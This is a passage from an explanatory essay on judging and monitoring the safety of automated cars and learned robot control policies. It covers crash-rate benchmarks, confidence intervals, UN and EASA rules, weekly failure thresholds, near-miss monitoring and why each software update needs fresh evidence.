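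A competent and careful driver is safer than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or reading their messages. Suppose human drivers in a city have 2 injury crashes per million miles, and that impaired drivers cover 5% of the miles but cause 30% of the crashes. The remaining drivers then have 1.47 crashes per million miles. An automated car with 1.8 would have a crash rate 10% below the average but 22% above that of unimpaired drivers. Its maker could truthfully advertise it as safer than human drivers, even though it would fail the competent and careful standard.

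The usual reply is that the average driver is the right comparison for public health. If the car replaces trips by all kinds of drivers in proportion, there will be 1.8 crashes instead of 2, and delaying it until it matches the careful driver means more injuries in the meantime. The average is also the only benchmark we can measure directly, since crash statistics don't record how careful drivers are. Both points are fair, but the first depends on which trips the car replaces. If it mostly replaces trips by professional taxi drivers, who may already be careful, it could add crashes even though it is safer than the average driver.

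A large enough advantage makes the dispute less important. If an operator's cars had driven 50 million miles in that city with 40 injury crashes, their rate would be 0.8 per million miles, with a 95% interval of 0.57 to 1.09. Even the upper end is below the careful driver's 1.47. The same mileage would be much weaker evidence about deaths. With no fatal crashes, the 95% upper bound would be about 6 deaths per 100 million miles, over five times the human rate on which the RAND study based its figure of 275 million miles.

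A low crash rate also doesn't show that a car meets the other half of the standard. A car might drive very well overall but consistently fail to detect people lying in the road. A careful driver wouldn't make that mistake, and if the manufacturer knows about it and could fix it, it is hard to call the remaining risk reasonable.

The UN rules also bar an automated driving system from relying on self-modifying, real-time learning, according to Bennett Jones. A company can still train a policy by trial and error and freeze it before deployment, but it couldn't let each car keep adjusting its policy on public roads, even under a cap like the one in SPoRt. The ban might also cover a shield that grants more freedom after each episode.

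### Which failure rate should trigger action?

Rules that require an argument instead of a test result depend heavily on what happens after approval. According to UN News, the UN framework requires manufacturers to monitor and report on their vehicles' performance. EASA's Issue 02 is more specific. It lists metrics, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods for applicants to define in advance, and lets them choose the numbers.

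For example, the delivery fleet's threshold of 0.000023 failures per trip would allow 1,000 failures a year, or about 19 a week. Suppose the verified policy's true failure rate is half the threshold.

| Failures in a week | What the count implies | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 19 | Consistent with the threshold | Continue, but look into each failure |
| 20 to 27 | Above the threshold, possibly by chance | Restrict speed or routes, and investigate |
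| 28 or more | Above the threshold at 95% confidence | Withdraw the policy, and refine it before it returns |

A policy at half the threshold would reach 20 failures in a week by chance only about once in nine years, so the middle row rarely causes a false alarm. A policy at twice the threshold would reach 28 in about 96% of weeks. The rule is slower to detect small excesses, since a policy 20% above the threshold would reach 28 in only about one week in six.

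The 95% applies to a single week. A policy exactly at the threshold would have an 84% chance of at least one such week in a year. A team that dislikes this can use a sequential test. Here, though, the error does not reduce safety and results in a few days with the slow policy.

The designer has to prove that the policy is good enough before the robots enter service. If the company then waits for proof that the policy is bad before acting, the people in the hall bear the risk while the evidence is unclear. This is a reason to include the middle row, with a mild response that needs little evidence.

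The company sometimes needs to act even when the number of failures is within the limit. Twelve failures in a week is well within it, but if nine of them happen at the same crossing, the company should close that crossing to the robots until it knows why. If engineers can reproduce a serious failure at will from a particular starting position, the company should stop using that position, even if the failure has occurred only once.

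Serious injuries are too rare to show quickly that risk has risen. The company tolerates one a year, and even if the rate tripled, the first would take four months on average. EASA therefore includes near misses among the data to collect. For the robot, these could be emergency stops and people passed at less than half a metre, which are common enough to reveal a trend within days. But a designer should periodically check that near misses still correlate with collisions, because a policy trained to avoid emergency stops may learn to pass people at just over the distance that triggers one.

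Monitoring the conditions of use may give the quickest warning that a policy no longer meets its safety threshold. EASA asks applicants to record data that show whether the design assumptions still hold. In the earlier example, the robot failed with probability 0.001 in a quiet hall and 0.04 in a crowded one, and the tests assumed crowds on 10% of trips. At δ = 0.01, the policy stops meeting the threshold once crowds are present on more than 23% of trips. A company can detect a change in that share sooner than a change in the failure rate, because every trip provides data on crowding but collisions are rare. It could therefore restrict the robots at busy hours once the share of crowded trips reaches 20%, before the extra collisions occur.

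### Why an update reopens the verdict

A policy's service record, like a proof or a test result, doesn't carry over to a new release. Companies may be tempted to overlook this because a long record looks reassuring.

An operator with 50 million miles and 40 injury crashes has a rate of 0.8 per million miles. If its current software has driven only the last 5 million of those miles, with 4 crashes, the rate is the same, but the 95% interval runs from 0.22 to 2.05, so that record doesn't show that the software crashes less often than the average driver. The earlier miles help only if the company can show that the new version is probably no worse. The FAA accepts service experience from similar systems only if the manufacturer identifies the differences and explains why the older record still applies. Two networks with the same architecture and different weights look identical on a diagram but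 may behave quite differently at a blind corner.

Changes to other parts of the system matter even when the policy stays the same. A new camera driver that brightens the image changes what the policy observes, and softer tyres change how far the robot travels after it brakes. EASA expects evidence of change management throughout a system's life. For a learned controller, this should cover any change that alters its inputs or the effects of its actions.

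The weekly counts have to restart with each release. If the fleet averaged 10 failures a week for 51 weeks and a bad update causes 38 in the next, the yearly average rises only to about 10.5, so a manager who watches that figure will see nothing wrong.

Releasing the update to part of the fleet first limits the damage. At a threshold of δ = 0.000023 failures per trip, showing with 95% confidence that the new version meets the threshold takes about 130,000 trips without a failure, which 100 robots complete in 11 days. If the new version fails at twice the threshold rate, those robots will have about six failures, whereas the full fleet would have had about 60. Even a good policy that fails at half the threshold rate would have one or two, so the company should plan a longer trial that allows for a few failures and keep the old version ready on every robot until the trial ends.
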